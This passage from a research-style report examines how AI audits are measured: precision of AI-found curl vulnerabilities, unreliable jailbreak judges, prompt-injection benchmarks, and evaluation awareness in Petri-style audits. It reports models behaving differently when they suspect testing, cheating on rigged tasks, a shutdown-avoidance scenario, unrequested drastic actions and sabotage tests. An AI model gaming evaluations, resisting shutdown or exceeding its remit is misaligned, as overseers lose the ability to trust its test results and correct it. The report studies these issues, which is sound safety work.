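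Stenberg's *Approaching zero bugs?* (2026) proposes a different sign of progress, the age of newly discovered flaws. If tools were finding nearly everything, the old flaws would run out, and new reports would mostly concern recent code. In April 2026, the average and median ages of curl's known vulnerabilities had not begun to fall. Two months later, Stenberg's *[Daniel's week] June 26, 2026* reported that the project had just fixed a flaw dating from March 2001, a record. The release included fixes for six vulnerabilities that AISLE had reported.

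Stenberg acknowledges that data from one project can't support broad conclusions. The measure also has the same weakness as capture-recapture. The age of new findings could fall because the tools had found all the old flaws they could recognise, even though others remained. A high age therefore suggests that a search is incomplete more strongly than a low age suggests that it is nearly finished.

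### Who thinks of the scenarios

A model auditing code can read a file that nobody told it to examine, but the auditor in a Petri audit starts from a seed instruction. People wrote all 181 seed instructions in the January 2026 library, so the standard audit is unlikely to include a situation that none of them thought of.

Anthropic says most of the work of writing seeds is listing a wide range of possible behaviours and scenarios. Its researchers take ideas from real incidents, other safety research and conversations with colleagues, and they include some behaviours that may matter only for more capable models. They then discard ideas that seem redundant, unclear or unlikely to produce an informative result. This filtering makes sense because each audit costs money and takes time to read. But testing drafts on current models favours scenarios that those models fail, and a future model may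 fail in a scenario that current models handle well.

The library can grow. Anthropic has already expanded it once and has asked outside researchers to contribute more seeds. Seeds from people who do different work and speak different languages should add more coverage than the same number from one team, because the contributors are less likely to overlook the same things. But without a complete list of situations to compare the library with, nobody can say how close 181 or 1,810 seeds is to being sufficient.

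Another reply is that auditors can propose scenarios themselves, as Bloom and SIRAJ do. SIRAJ covered nearly twice as many sequences of tool use when the model writing its test cases could see earlier test cases, which is direct evidence that designers can make an automated red teamer's tests more varied.

The gain was along only one dimension, though. The researchers had chosen the four categories of risk in advance, and two different sequences of tools can expose the same weakness. Rewarding an auditor mainly for success can reduce the variety of its tests, as happened when Perez and colleagues' question-writing model kept using the word "invisible". A model that proposes its own scenarios may also miss the same situations as the people whose writing it was trained on. Adding its scenarios to a library written by people would then increase the number of tests more than the coverage.

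Testers can rely less on imagination by sampling from actual use. Jones and colleagues suggest building test sets from past queries or from a small trial release. The rule of three and their forecasts are more reliable with such a sample, because it comes from the population that developers want to know about. But the sample will contain few examples of uses that are not yet common, and attackers can change their approach once they see how the model responds.

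## Whether a reported finding is true

Wider coverage produces more reports, and some of them will be wrong. People who disagree about whether a finding is "real" are often answering different questions, such as whether the program did what the report describes or whether an attacker could exploit that behavior. Words such as "confirmed" and "successful" can leave it unclear which of at least four questions has been answered.

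| Question | For code | For a model |
|---|---|---|
| Did it happen? | The program behaves as the report describes | The target gave the reply or took the action |
| Is it a flaw? | The behaviour breaks a rule the software should keep | The reply breaks the rule under test |
| Does it matter in practice? | An attacker could reach the flaw and gain something | Somebody could use the reply to do harm |
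| Does the headline rate measure what its name suggests? | "True positives" are flaws that need fixing | "Attack success" means that the target did something harmful |

Running a program or reading the transcript of a model's replies usually shows what happened. The other questions need more evidence, as curl's maintainers found with a bug in the code that checks security certificates. A certificate can cover a whole family of web addresses, and curl wrongly accepted such a certificate for an address that began with a dot. Nobody disputed the bug, and the team fixed it in December 2025. But they decided it was not a vulnerability, because the internet's naming system doesn't allow such addresses, so an attack would mostly require access to the victim's own machine.

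The person who reported the bug appealed to MITRE, which oversees the CVE catalogue. Stenberg's *A CVE dispute* (2026) describes how MITRE contacted the curl team three times before agreeing with the team in June 2026. Stenberg is strict because curl runs in roughly thirty billion places. Every new CVE makes security teams around the world check and update their copies, so a needless one wastes a lot of their time.

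### Five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in curl

An audit of curl with Claude Mythos Preview shows how much can depend on what "confirmed" means. Stenberg had accepted an offer of access to the model through the Linux Foundation but never received access, so someone who already had it ran the audit for him. Stenberg's *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) describes the results he received on 6 May 2026. The audit covered 178,000 lines of code and listed five "confirmed security vulnerabilities".

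The curl security team spent several hours on the five reported findings. Three were false positives, because they described shortcomings that curl's documentation already mentions. One was an ordinary bug, and the last was a vulnerability that the team rated low severity.

According to the audit's notes on method, helper agents read the files in parallel, and the main session then checked each candidate finding against the source code. The model therefore "confirmed" its findings by rereading the code. Rereading can catch a misread line, but it is less likely to reveal that the maintainers know about a behaviour and have warned programmers about it.

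The audit's precision depends on what counts as a true finding. It is 20% (one in five) if only vulnerabilities count, and 40% if any bug counts. The three false positives described shortcomings that do exist, so precision is arguably 100% if a finding only has to describe curl's behavior correctly.

Five findings are also too few for a reliable rate, since one in five is compatible with a long-run precision anywhere from under 1% to about 72%. And curl was a hard target, because other AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 fixes in the previous eight to ten months. Precision falls as real flaws become rarer, even if the tool is just as good.

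The audit also reported about twenty bugs that the model did not classify as vulnerabilities, and Stenberg found barely any false positives among them. The model seems to have been good at spotting mistakes in curl and much worse at identifying which ones were security problems. In the later delivery from Anthropic's OSS Scanner, nearly all the suspected vulnerabilities also pointed to something that needed fixing, but the team confirmed only one in nine as a vulnerability.

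An audit can also miss flaws in areas it lists as covered. This one listed HTTP/2, a protocol for fetching web pages, but missed the high-severity HTTP/2 flaw that curl fixed in October, which was already in the code.

Garrity, who works for the security vendor VulnCheck, cites the curl audit as a reason to doubt Anthropic's true positive rate, which was then 91.4%. Garrity also cites Anthropic's public ledger, which had 247 findings marked as withdrawn or duplicate and only 202 marked as fixed. The ledger counts are weak evidence because Anthropic also withdraws an entry when the finding duplicates a known issue or when an edit to its details creates a new entry, so a withdrawn finding may be real.

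The comparison with curl is fairer, but it mixes two definitions of a true positive. Anthropic's rate includes real bugs that maintainers won't fix, so an outside firm might have counted some of curl's documented shortcomings as true positives. The high rate on Anthropic's dashboard and the low rate in curl's own review could therefore both be correct.

### Which findings the reviewers saw

The dashboard's 94.2% true positive rate is based on the one in six candidates that outside firms had reviewed. Applying it to the rest assumes the firms saw a representative sample, which they probably didn't, since Anthropic prioritizes critical and high-severity findings.

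Figures from May show how strong this selection was. According to Anthropic, Mythos Preview had rated 6,202 of its 23,019 candidates (27%) as high or critical. Of the roughly 1,900 candidates that reviewers had assessed, 1,752 (about 92%) had one of these ratings. Echo, a company that sells software supply-chain security, warned in Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* that the rate might describe only the best candidates.

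It is less clear that the selection made the rate look better. Subtracting the 1,752 high and critical candidates from the May totals leaves about 148 with lower ratings, of which reviewers confirmed about 139, or 94%. The rate for high and critical candidates was slightly lower, at 90.6%. (These numbers are approximate because Anthropic's own staff assessed a few of the 1,752.) But the 148 were less than 1% of the lower-rated candidates, and they may not have been typical either.

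How easy a finding is to check could matter more than its severity. The dashboard's candidates include crashes, which are nearly always real errors, and untested hypotheses, which may not be flaws. If the firms checked the crashes first, the remaining candidates would include a larger share of hypotheses and probably a smaller share of real flaws.

The next table shows what different assumptions about the 31,590 unreviewed candidates would mean for the whole list in November.

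| Share of unreviewed candidates that are real | Real findings in total | Share of all 37,966 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 94.2% | about 35,800 | 94% |
| 50% | about 21,800 | 57% |
| 20% | about 12,300 | 32% |

Every row is consistent with the published 94.2%. If reviewers checked a random sample of 300 unreviewed candidates, they could estimate the share of real ones to within about six percentage points, which would narrow the range considerably.

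An earlier figure was even less informative about false alarms. Anthropic had said that security contractors agreed with the model's severity ratings in 89% of 198 cases. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* objected that this does not show how often the model wrongly flagged sound code. The 89% is not a precision figure, because it measures only agreement on severity within a selected group of findings.

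### How serious the flaws are

Claude assigns a severity rating when it first analyses a finding. An outside firm may assign another during triage, and the maintainers may assign a third, usually in a published advisory. Echo and VulnCheck have both compared these ratings and found Claude's too high. Both companies sell security products, and VulnCheck benefits if customers distrust ready-made ratings, because its products are meant to help them decide which flaws to fix first.

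Echo compared the model's severity ratings for 27 published flaws with maintainers' ratings and independent scores under CVSS, a standard 0-to-10 scale. The ratings differed for 14 flaws, and the model's was higher for 13 of them. Only one of the model's eight "critical" ratings was confirmed.

Mythos Preview rated two of the flaws too severely because it missed limits on how an attacker could use them. In Temporal Server, which runs automated workflows, it reported a critical flaw that would let an attacker control other users' workflows. The maintainers scored the flaw 2.3, or low, because the attacker would already need a privileged internal credential. The model also reported a critical flaw in the storage program MinIO. An outside firm rated that flaw high, and MinIO settled on medium because an attacker would need an existing administrator's token and could only read data. Source code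 alone often doesn't show who holds such credentials or how people run the program.

VulnCheck's comparison, in Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* (2026), found a larger gap. Among findings that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical and maintainers 51.3%. Garrity doesn't give the number of findings. He also complains that the ledger omits the inputs behind each severity rating, so outsiders can't tell which assumption caused a disagreement.

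Anthropic's dashboard has a much larger comparison, of 1,868 findings, but with the outside firms' ratings instead of the maintainers'.

| Claude's rating | Firm: critical | Firm: high | Firm: medium | Firm: low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 170 | 110 | 8 | 14 |
| High | 14 | 1,079 | 23 | 12 |
| Medium | 2 | 33 | 367 | 2 |
| Low | 3 | 0 | 4 | 27 |

The firms agreed with Claude's severity rating on 1,643 findings, or 88%. Of the 225 disagreements, Claude's rating was higher in 169 and lower in 56. Most of the higher ratings were "critical" ratings that a firm reduced to high, and the firms upheld only 56% of Claude's critical ratings. However, Claude and the firms rated almost the same share of findings high or above, 77% and 76% respectively.

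The maintainers in VulnCheck's comparison disagree with Claude much more than the firms do, possibly because they know more about how people use their software, as in the MinIO case. The dashboard's table also has a selection problem. It covers only reviewed findings on the ledger, which lists those that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. Because Anthropic prioritises serious flaws, a finding that a firm downgraded from high to low may be less likely to appear in the table.

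The May figures, which cover all the high and critical candidates that reviewers had assessed by then, support this explanation. Of the 1,587 candidates that reviewers judged real, they kept 1,094 (69%) at high or critical. The equivalent share in the November table is 96%. The models may have become better at rating severity between May and November, but selection could account for much of the difference.

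Calling a rating "inflated" also assumes that somebody else's rating is correct, and people disagree about severity too. The one vulnerability from the curl audit is an example. Curl could reuse a connection that had started unencrypted and then switched to encryption, even when its encryption settings didn't match the ones the new transfer required. OSV's *CURL-CVE-2026-8286* (2026), an entry in a public database of flaws, credits a researcher "powered by Mythos" with the discovery.

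curl's *CVE-2026-8286* (2026) rates the flaw low. Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-8286* (2026) shows a CVSS score of 8.1, which is high, but Ubuntu gives the flaw low priority because curl does. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-8286* calls it "Important". If a model had rated this flaw high, a comparison with CVSS would have counted the rating as correct and a comparison with the maintainers would have counted it as inflated.

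The curl team rates flaws from curl's own point of view because it can't know how each user runs the program. Stenberg says the project basically doesn't believe in CVSS. Claude's "critical" ratings are clearly too high by the standards of both firms and maintainers, but it is much less certain how inflated its ratings are overall.

### When a judge reports a successful attack

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares judges' and people's decisions about whether a model's reply was harmful. The researchers took 100 harmful requests from HarmBench and used five kinds of attack on four open-weight models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. People then labelled 6,642 of the replies that a judge named StrongREJECT had marked as harmful.

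The human labellers rated replies from 1 (a plain refusal) to 5 (full compliance) and counted anything from 3 up as harmful, including partial answers with heavy warnings. They also counted instructions that wouldn't work if the model was trying to comply. Even so, they found only 1,437 of the replies harmful and 5,205 harmless, so about 78% of the "successes" they checked were false alarms. The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless replies.

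The researchers then tested four other judges on 2,746 of these replies, half of them harmful and half harmless. The judges' average accuracy was below 60%, and guessing would give 50%. Accuracy also varied with the target model. One judge correctly judged 45% of the replies that Llama-3.1-8B gave to undisguised requests, and 58% of those from a larger Gemma model.

These figures are close to chance, but the judges would probably have been right much more often across all the replies in an ordinary audit. StrongREJECT had already marked every reply in the test as harmful, so most of the obvious refusals, which are easy to judge, were missing. But an attack success rate counts the replies that a judge marks as harmful, so mistakes among those replies affect it directly. The study can't show how many harmful replies StrongREJECT missed, because people didn't label any that it had cleared.

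False alarms are especially damaging when an attack makes many attempts. The Best-of-N attack tries up to 10,000 variations of a request, and a standard evaluation counts the request as a success if the judge flags any reply. Suppose the target refuses every time and the judge wrongly flags one refusal in 1,000. The chance of at least one false alarm in 10,000 tries is more than 99.99%, so the audit will report an attack success rate of nearly 100% against a model that never complied. In one of the paper's comparisons, Best-of-N had the highest success rate of any attack before the researchers corrected for false alarms and the lowest afterwards.

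The researchers suggest collecting several flagged replies for each request instead of stopping at the first. They also built a smaller benchmark from the 41 requests that were easiest to judge, which raised average accuracy to 70%. The smaller benchmark gives a more reliable measurement but covers less, since harms that are hard to recognise are the most likely to be left out.

### Eight answers to the same question

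Some disagreements between judges come from mistakes and others from different ideas of harm. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 papers on red teaming language models. Of these, 66 reported attack success rates, but only five developed their own definition of harmfulness. Another 23 gave no definition, and most of the rest relied on an earlier paper, a rating scale or the judge's built-in standard.

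Wan and colleagues collected 2,080 replies from two attacks on two older Llama models, with 520 requests for each combination. They gave the same replies to eight automated evaluators. One only searched for phrases typical of a refusal, three were classifiers, and four were GPT-4o with different instructions. For GCG, an attack that adds computer-generated text to a request, one of the researchers also labelled all 1,040 replies by hand and found 48 successes.

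The paper gives each evaluator's misses and false alarms for those 1,040 replies, so precision and recall can be calculated. The table shows five of the eight evaluators.

| Evaluator | Successes counted | Correct | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | 68 | 41 | 60% | 85% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 65 | 45 | 69% | 94% |
| HarmBench classifier | 33 | 27 | 82% | 56% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 58 | 13 | 22% | 27% |
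| GPT-4o, yes or no, with stated criteria | 47 | 39 | 83% | 81% |

OpenAI Moderation counted 58 successes, fairly close to the human total of 48, but only 13 of its 58 were correct. The totals were similar because its false alarms nearly offset its misses. A plausible overall success rate is therefore poor evidence that a judge's individual verdicts are correct.

The same errors changed the comparison between the two models. Under the human labels, the success rates were similar, at 4.2% for Llama 2 and 5.0% for Llama 3. The HarmBench classifier made Llama 2 look more vulnerable, at 4.4% compared with 1.9% for Llama 3, mainly because it missed fake news and fake reviews written by Llama 3. This gap was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. OpenAI Moderation made Llama 3 look more vulnerable, at 7.7% compared with 3.5% for Llama 2. It reads the reply without the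 request, and it flagged refusals that mentioned bombs.

Other disagreements were about what should count as a successful attack. One target agreed to a request for bomb-making instructions, then gave a recipe for a sauce. The human annotator called this a failed attack because the target hadn't provided what the request asked for. A check that looks only for refusal phrases can't make that distinction. For serious requests such as weapons and hacking, the annotator counted steps towards the goal as a success even if they wouldn't work. For fake news, the reply had to be capable of causing harm, so an obvious joke didn't count. Another researcher could reasonably choose different rules, and Wan and colleagues treat their labels as a reference point, not as the truth.

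Even with the same judge and the same replies, the scoring threshold can change the result. On a scale from 1 to 5, counting scores of 3 or higher as successes gave a success rate of 4.6%, while counting only 5s gave 1.3%.

### Why agreement is not enough

Judges agree much more often in some audits. *AgentRedBench* (Dingeto and Leeney, 2026) tested agents that read emails, calendars and business records in which an attacker had planted misleading content. The researchers work for StackOne, which built the protective filter tested in the paper. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the judge, and GPT-5.4 judged 178 attempts again as a check. In 92.1% of those cases, the two models agreed on whether harm had occurred.

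Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for agreement by luck, was 0.842. It is calculated as

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Here, the two judges would have agreed about half the time by chance.

In 11 of the 14 disagreements, GPT-5.4 found harm where Haiku had found none, and the reverse happened in the other three. This makes it less likely that Haiku, which had also played the attacker and the target in these attempts, favoured its own attacks by calling too many of them successful.

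The agreement is probably high because the judges had specific criteria for each scenario, such as whether the agent sent an email to the attacker's address. Checking the record for that event is easier than deciding how dangerous a piece of writing is. Audits of agents may therefore produce more reliable verdicts than audits of chatbots, at least when success is a visible action.

But this check compared two models with each other, not with people. Two judges that are each right 80% of the time, for example, can agree and both be wrong if they make the same mistakes.

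| | Independent mistakes | Mostly shared mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64% | 76% |
| One right, one wrong | 32% | 8% |
| Both wrong | 4% | 16% |
| Overall agreement | 68% | 92% |
| Share of agreed verdicts that are wrong | 6% | 17% |

The judges in the right-hand column agree 92% of the time, about as often as Haiku and GPT-5.4 do, but one in six of the verdicts they agree on is wrong. They are no more accurate than the judges in the middle column, and their higher agreement makes a second opinion less useful because the second judge seldom catches the first one's errors.

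*A Coin Flip for Safety* contains direct evidence that judges share mistakes. The researchers measured each judge's accuracy on the replies that all the other judges had got wrong. If the judges' mistakes had been independent, this would have been about the same as the judge's overall accuracy. For three of the judges, it was between 17% and 30%, compared with 51% to 59% overall. On several kinds of request, the judges were almost unanimous but consistently disagreed with people.

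One likely cause is that judges react to style. *A Coin Flip for Safety* cites earlier work in which starting a reply with an apology shifted judges' preferences by up to 98%. A third or fourth judge with the same weakness would increase agreement without making the verdicts more accurate.

### Correcting a success rate

If people label some of the judge's verdicts, an auditor can estimate the true number of successes. Suppose a judge counts 600 successes in 1,000 attempts, and human labels show a precision of 0.7 and a recall of 0.9. Multiplying by the precision gives the real successes among the flagged attempts:

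600 × 0.7 = 420

Dividing by the recall adds the successes that the judge missed:

420 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 467

The attack success rate falls from 60% to about 47% after correcting for the judge's 180 false alarms and about 47 missed successes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* corrects only for false alarms, because nobody labelled the replies its first judge had cleared. That kind of correction can leave the success rate too low, and in this example it would give 42%.

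It is tempting to measure a judge's precision once and use it to correct later audits, but precision changes with the number of real successes. The judge in the example raised 180 false alarms among about 533 failed attempts, a false alarm rate of 33.75%. Suppose it then audits a safer model and counts 450 successes in 1,000 attempts. Reusing the old precision gives 350 real successes (450 × 0.7 ÷ 0.9). If the judge's recall and false alarm rate have stayed the same, the right formula is

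true rate = (reported rate − false alarm rate) ÷ (recall − false alarm rate)

which gives (0.45 − 0.3375) ÷ (0.9 − 0.3375) = 0.2, or 200 successes. The judge's precision on the second model is only 40%.

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Rate reported by the judge | 60% | 45% |
| Estimate that reuses the old precision | 47% | 35% |
| True rate | 47% | 20% |

Attacks succeed less than half as often on the second model as on the first, but the judge's figures show only a moderate improvement. Judge errors can therefore hide a real improvement as well as show one that doesn't exist.

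Even this formula works only if the judge makes errors at the same rate on both models. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that judges' accuracy varies with both the target and the attack, so a careful correction needs fresh human labels for each combination of the two. It also needs labels for some of the attempts the judge cleared, to estimate recall.

### Comparing rates from different papers

Correcting for judge errors doesn't make success rates from two papers comparable if the papers define success differently. Wan and colleagues cite *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2025), in which Chouldechova and colleagues argue that such comparisons are unwarranted. A paper that counts every reply that isn't a refusal may report a higher rate than one that counts only replies that could cause harm, even if both score the same replies. The audit of Llama Scout described earlier had a success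 rate of 85% by its own count, but about 60% if only full compliance counts.

Papers also differ in what they count as one attempt, which can change the score for the same attack. An attack that works 10% of the time scores 10% if each try is counted separately, but about 65% if the test allows ten independent tries per request and counts the request as a success when any of them works. Both scores are valid, though the second may be closer to what a persistent attacker could achieve.

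The choice of test cases can matter just as much. Dingeto and Leeney started with 1,731 scenarios and kept 215 that had at least partly fooled Claude Haiku 4.5. Counting partial successes, they reported success rates from 32% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 81% for Gemini 3 Flash. They acknowledge that the selection makes these rates upper limits and that the ranking of the models is more meaningful. But the selection could also affect the ranking, because other models may have different weaknesses from Haiku's.

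The paper is also inconsistent about the denominator of its success rate. The researchers say in one place that they excluded scenarios in which the attacking model failed to produce a valid attack, and in another that they counted them as failed attacks. There were up to 14 such scenarios per model. For a model with 14 of them and 160 successes, excluding them would give a success rate of about 80% (160 ÷ 201), and counting them as failures would give about 74% (160 ÷ 215).

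Large differences measured on the same requests are safer to rely on. Wan and colleagues also used an attack that alters the target model itself to make it less likely to refuse. This attack succeeded far more often than GCG according to all eight evaluators, although their estimates of the gap ranged from 58 to 91 percentage points.

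## Whether behaviour in a test predicts behaviour in use

Even if a judge scores every reply in an audit correctly, the result can be a poor guide to what the target will do after release. The target may recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call *evaluation awareness*, and behave differently as a result. The test may also lack something that matters in ordinary use, such as a real company's files or a security team that responds to an attack. *Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* uses the standard scientific term "external validity" for the extent to which a result holds outside the experiment.

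Ordinary software runs the same way whoever is testing it, so evaluation awareness is a problem only when the target is a model. However, a test that leaves out conditions that occur in use can mislead people about code as well as models.

### What awareness does to behaviour

Leading models now often suspect that they are being tested. In 96% of runs in one of the UK AI Security Institute's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation. This figure comes from 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on findings that the institute published on 2 December 2026. In June, Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models' awareness of being tested had risen from near zero to close to the level of US models in a few months.

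A model can consider that it may be in a test and carry on as before, so how often this awareness changes a decision matters more than how often it occurs. Anthropic looked for such changes in Mythos 5.2 using interpretability tools, which read a model's internal states. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the finding that the readings connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that, readers can't tell how far to adjust the audit's other scores.

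Experiments on this question have had mixed results. An Apollo Research talk, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, describes one that Anthropic ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Researchers suppressed the model's internal features associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned tests much less and misbehaved more, which suggests that awareness of being tested had been making it look safer. But suppressing those features may also have made the model less alert to harmful requests, so awareness may not explain the whole change.

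peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, simply added a sentence to the prompt of a task designed to tempt models to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 normally cheated in 34% of runs. When the prompt began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, it cheated in only 7%. The same sentence barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the comparison covers only one task.

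The OpenAI study *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests, so the tests made them look less safe than they were.

Telling the models that they were in a test made no significant difference to their performance, but telling them what the test was for had a large effect. The correct objective and an incorrect one shifted performance in opposite directions. For example, an agent that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence might continue past a warning that would stop it in actual use. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* found a similar pattern in the open-weight model Qwen3-32B. The model complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning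 described them as tests of its abilities than when it described them as tests of its boundaries.

A high awareness score therefore shows that an audit's results may be distorted, but not in which direction.

### Petri 2.0's attempt to remove the clues

Anthropic distinguished two kinds of cues when it tried to make Petri's audits harder to recognise as tests. *Task-driven* cues come from the scenario itself. A test of whether a model will abuse power has to give it some power, and unusual authority, sensitive information or contradictory goals may indicate to the target that it is being tested. Removing these cues would change what the audit tests. *Environment-driven* cues come from clumsy staging, such as a user who behaves implausibly, tools that return contradictory results, or an obviously planted opportunity to misbehave. Designers can usually remove these without changing the purpose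 of the test.

Anthropic tried two ways to make the tests more realistic. The first was to rewrite the seed instructions. Researchers added specific names, places and background so that the auditor had less to invent, cut language that implied nobody was watching, and moved opportunities for bad behaviour to later in the conversation. The second was a realism classifier, a model that checked each of the auditor's actions before the target saw it and sent back any that looked implausible to be rewritten. The classifier had to ignore cues that came from the task itself, and it sometimes intervened too much or too little because the line between these and other cues is unclear.

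The researchers tested the remedies on 10 target models with two auditors and three judges. Awareness fell in most targets, especially recent Claude models.

| Remedy | Median relative fall in evaluation awareness, Claude models |
|---|---|
| Rewritten seed instructions | 21.7% |
| Realism classifier | 37.2% |
| Both | 47.3% |

These are relative falls. If a target had voiced suspicion in 30 of 100 audits, a fall of 47.3% would leave about 16. If each remedy removed its usual share of awareness regardless of the other, the two together would cut it by about 51% (1 − 0.783 × 0.628). The actual fall of 47.3% is close to that, which suggests that the remedies mostly dealt with different clues, although medians from several models don't combine exactly.

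The experiment measured only awareness that the targets stated in their output. Anthropic expected more realistic audits to reduce unstated awareness too, but had no concrete evidence of how much. The researchers revised the audits by hand until the targets expressed less suspicion, so they may have removed the clues that models mention and left others that models notice without mentioning.

Most targets misbehaved about as often as before, but several showed less *unprompted initiative* (drastic action that nobody had requested). The likely reason is that some targets overlooked the better-hidden opportunities to misbehave, not that their behaviour improved.

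### Comparing audits with real use

Counting how often a model's output mentions a possible test misses any suspicion left unstated. Researchers can instead ask a model whether a transcript looks like a test, but the answers are hard to interpret because models also classify real conversations as tests. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes confidently labelled genuine coding sessions as evaluations.

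In one test of realism, a judge receives two transcripts, one from an audit and one from real use, and has to pick out the audit. The *realism win rate* is the share of pairs in which the judge picks wrongly. If an audit transcript is paired with 25 real ones and the judge picks wrongly 5 times, its win rate is 20%. A rate of 50% would mean that the judge did no better than guessing.

The count of spoken suspicions gives a lower bound on how often targets consider that they may be in a test, because a target that mentions a test must have considered one. The win rate is closer to a measure of the most a target could recognise, because a model that can pick out the audit when asked may never have considered the question during the audit.

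The choice of real transcripts affects the result. If the real transcripts are all routine programming and the audit involves sabotage, the judge can identify the test just by choosing the more dramatic transcript. Kissane and colleagues added real conversations with harmful requests or vulnerable users to reduce this problem, but their comparison sets contained only 25 to 30 transcripts. They also had Sonnet 4.5 judge real conversations against one another, and it tended to pick the harmful ones as the tests, so a perfect imitation of a harmful conversation would probably score below 50% with that judge.

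### Four ways to make an audit more realistic

An ordinary Petri auditor invents the target's whole world as it goes along. Researchers have tried four ways to reduce or improve that invention.

| Method | What is real or fixed | What the auditor still makes up |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment resources | system prompts, tool definitions and codebases from real use, for the auditor to copy or adapt | the user's messages and the tools' results |
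| Critique refinement | nothing, but a copy of the target helps choose each action | everything, in several drafts |
| Dish | the system prompt and tool definitions of a real coding tool | the user's messages and most tool results |
| Blueprints | a written plan of the files, tools, system prompt and user, the same in every repeat | the conversation and the exact contents of files |

Kissane and colleagues tested deployment resources in five scenarios. In each, Sonnet 4.5 had to debug a program with a test it could not pass honestly, and was told not to modify the tests. The resources raised the average win rate from 4.6% to 32.8%. Sonnet 4.5's cheating rate did not change significantly, so in this case the less realistic audits had produced about the same result.

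A more dramatic scenario was harder to disguise. It warned Claude Sonnet 4 that it would soon be shut down and gave it a chance to prevent this. Giving the auditor real resources, such as a genuine codebase, did little to make this implausible story believable, and the win rate stayed near zero. Rewriting the seed instruction in more detail raised the win rate to 15.0%, and adding the resources as well raised it only to 19.3%.

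Critique refinement, introduced in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, spends more computation on each of the auditor's actions. In the main version:

1. The auditor drafts four candidates for its next action.
2. A copy of the target criticises each candidate's realism, the auditor rewrites it, and the copy chooses between the old and new versions. This happens twice for each candidate.
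3. The four survivors go through a knockout contest, again judged by a copy of the target, and the audit continues with the winner.

On 149 of Petri's seed instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.6's win rate rose from 10% to 26% and Gemini 3.5 Flash's from 14% to 23%. Claude Opus 4.8's rose from 2% to 7% and GPT-5.5's from 1% to 6%. Because copies of the target both chose the actions and judged the finished transcripts, some of the gain may reflect what that model rates as realistic.

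With about the same amount of computation, an ordinary auditor could instead run a longer audit, taking 235 turns rather than 30 and exploring several branches. On Sonnet 4.6, the most realistic of these branches had a win rate of 18%, compared with 28% for critique refinement on the same smaller set of scenarios. But the most worrying branch was more worrying than what critique refinement usually produced, partly because picking the worst of several attempts raises the score. Researchers who want as many examples of bad behaviour as possible may do better with the longer audits, at least while models rarely seem to be gaming them.

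Making an audit more realistic can also change what it tests. The refined audits departed further from their seed instructions, especially when GPT-5.5 was the critic. Its criticism took the audit's purpose into account only 9% of the time, compared with 49% for Opus 4.8. The win rate still improved on scenarios that stayed close to their original purpose.

In the refined audits, scores for concerning behaviour rose for three of the four targets and fell for GPT-5.5. Much of GPT-5.5's bad behaviour in the ordinary audits was drastic action, such as emailing a regulator, after it had found evidence of wrongdoing, been bluntly ordered to stand down and had nobody to turn to. Those conditions never occurred together in the refined audits, and GPT-5.5 raised its concerns inside the company instead. Sonnet 4.6 refused openly harmful requests in the ordinary audits, but in the refined ones it often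 went along with harm embedded in routine work, even after noting the problem in its reasoning. The targets faced different situations in the two sets of audits, so neither set of scores is simply a more accurate version of the other.

Dish tests coding agents by running the target inside a real coding tool, such as Claude Code, in a sealed environment. Meridian Labs' *How Dish Differs from Petri* explains that the tool supplies its own system prompt and tool definitions. But when the target tries to read a file or run a command, Dish intercepts the call and the auditor writes the result. The auditor also rewrites details that the tool adds automatically, such as the name of the current folder, if they contradict the scenario.

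In 24 coding audits, 12 of which were rephrasings of the other 12, Dish raised Sonnet 4.6's win rate from 9% to 21%. It raised Opus 4.8's only from 2% to 3%, and GPT-5.5's from 0.1% to 3%. Combining Dish with critique refinement worked better than either alone for every target, but the stronger models could still nearly always identify the audit when they saw it beside a real transcript.

Blueprints mainly make repeated audits comparable. Models write a story about how an AI agent might sabotage its work, check it for coherence, and turn it into a plan that specifies the files, tools, system prompt and simulated user. The auditor can then carry out the plan without having to invent the setting as it goes. In a trial on Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, researchers ran 16 scenarios five times each with blueprints and five times each with ordinary Petri, for 160 audits in all. With blueprints, the folders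 were identical across repeats and the files were similar. Without them, repeats of the same scenario were more like different audits on one topic.

The trial found no clear case of sabotage with either method. In three of the ordinary audits, the target wrote that it was in a test. In one of these, it wrote that a "test mock" might be intercepting its commands and returning false errors. No target in the blueprint audits wrote anything similar, but three cases are too few to show that blueprints are more realistic. If both methods were equally likely to prompt such statements, all three cases would come from the ordinary audits about one time in eight. The researchers did not measure win rates.

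### Whether realism solves the problem or hides it

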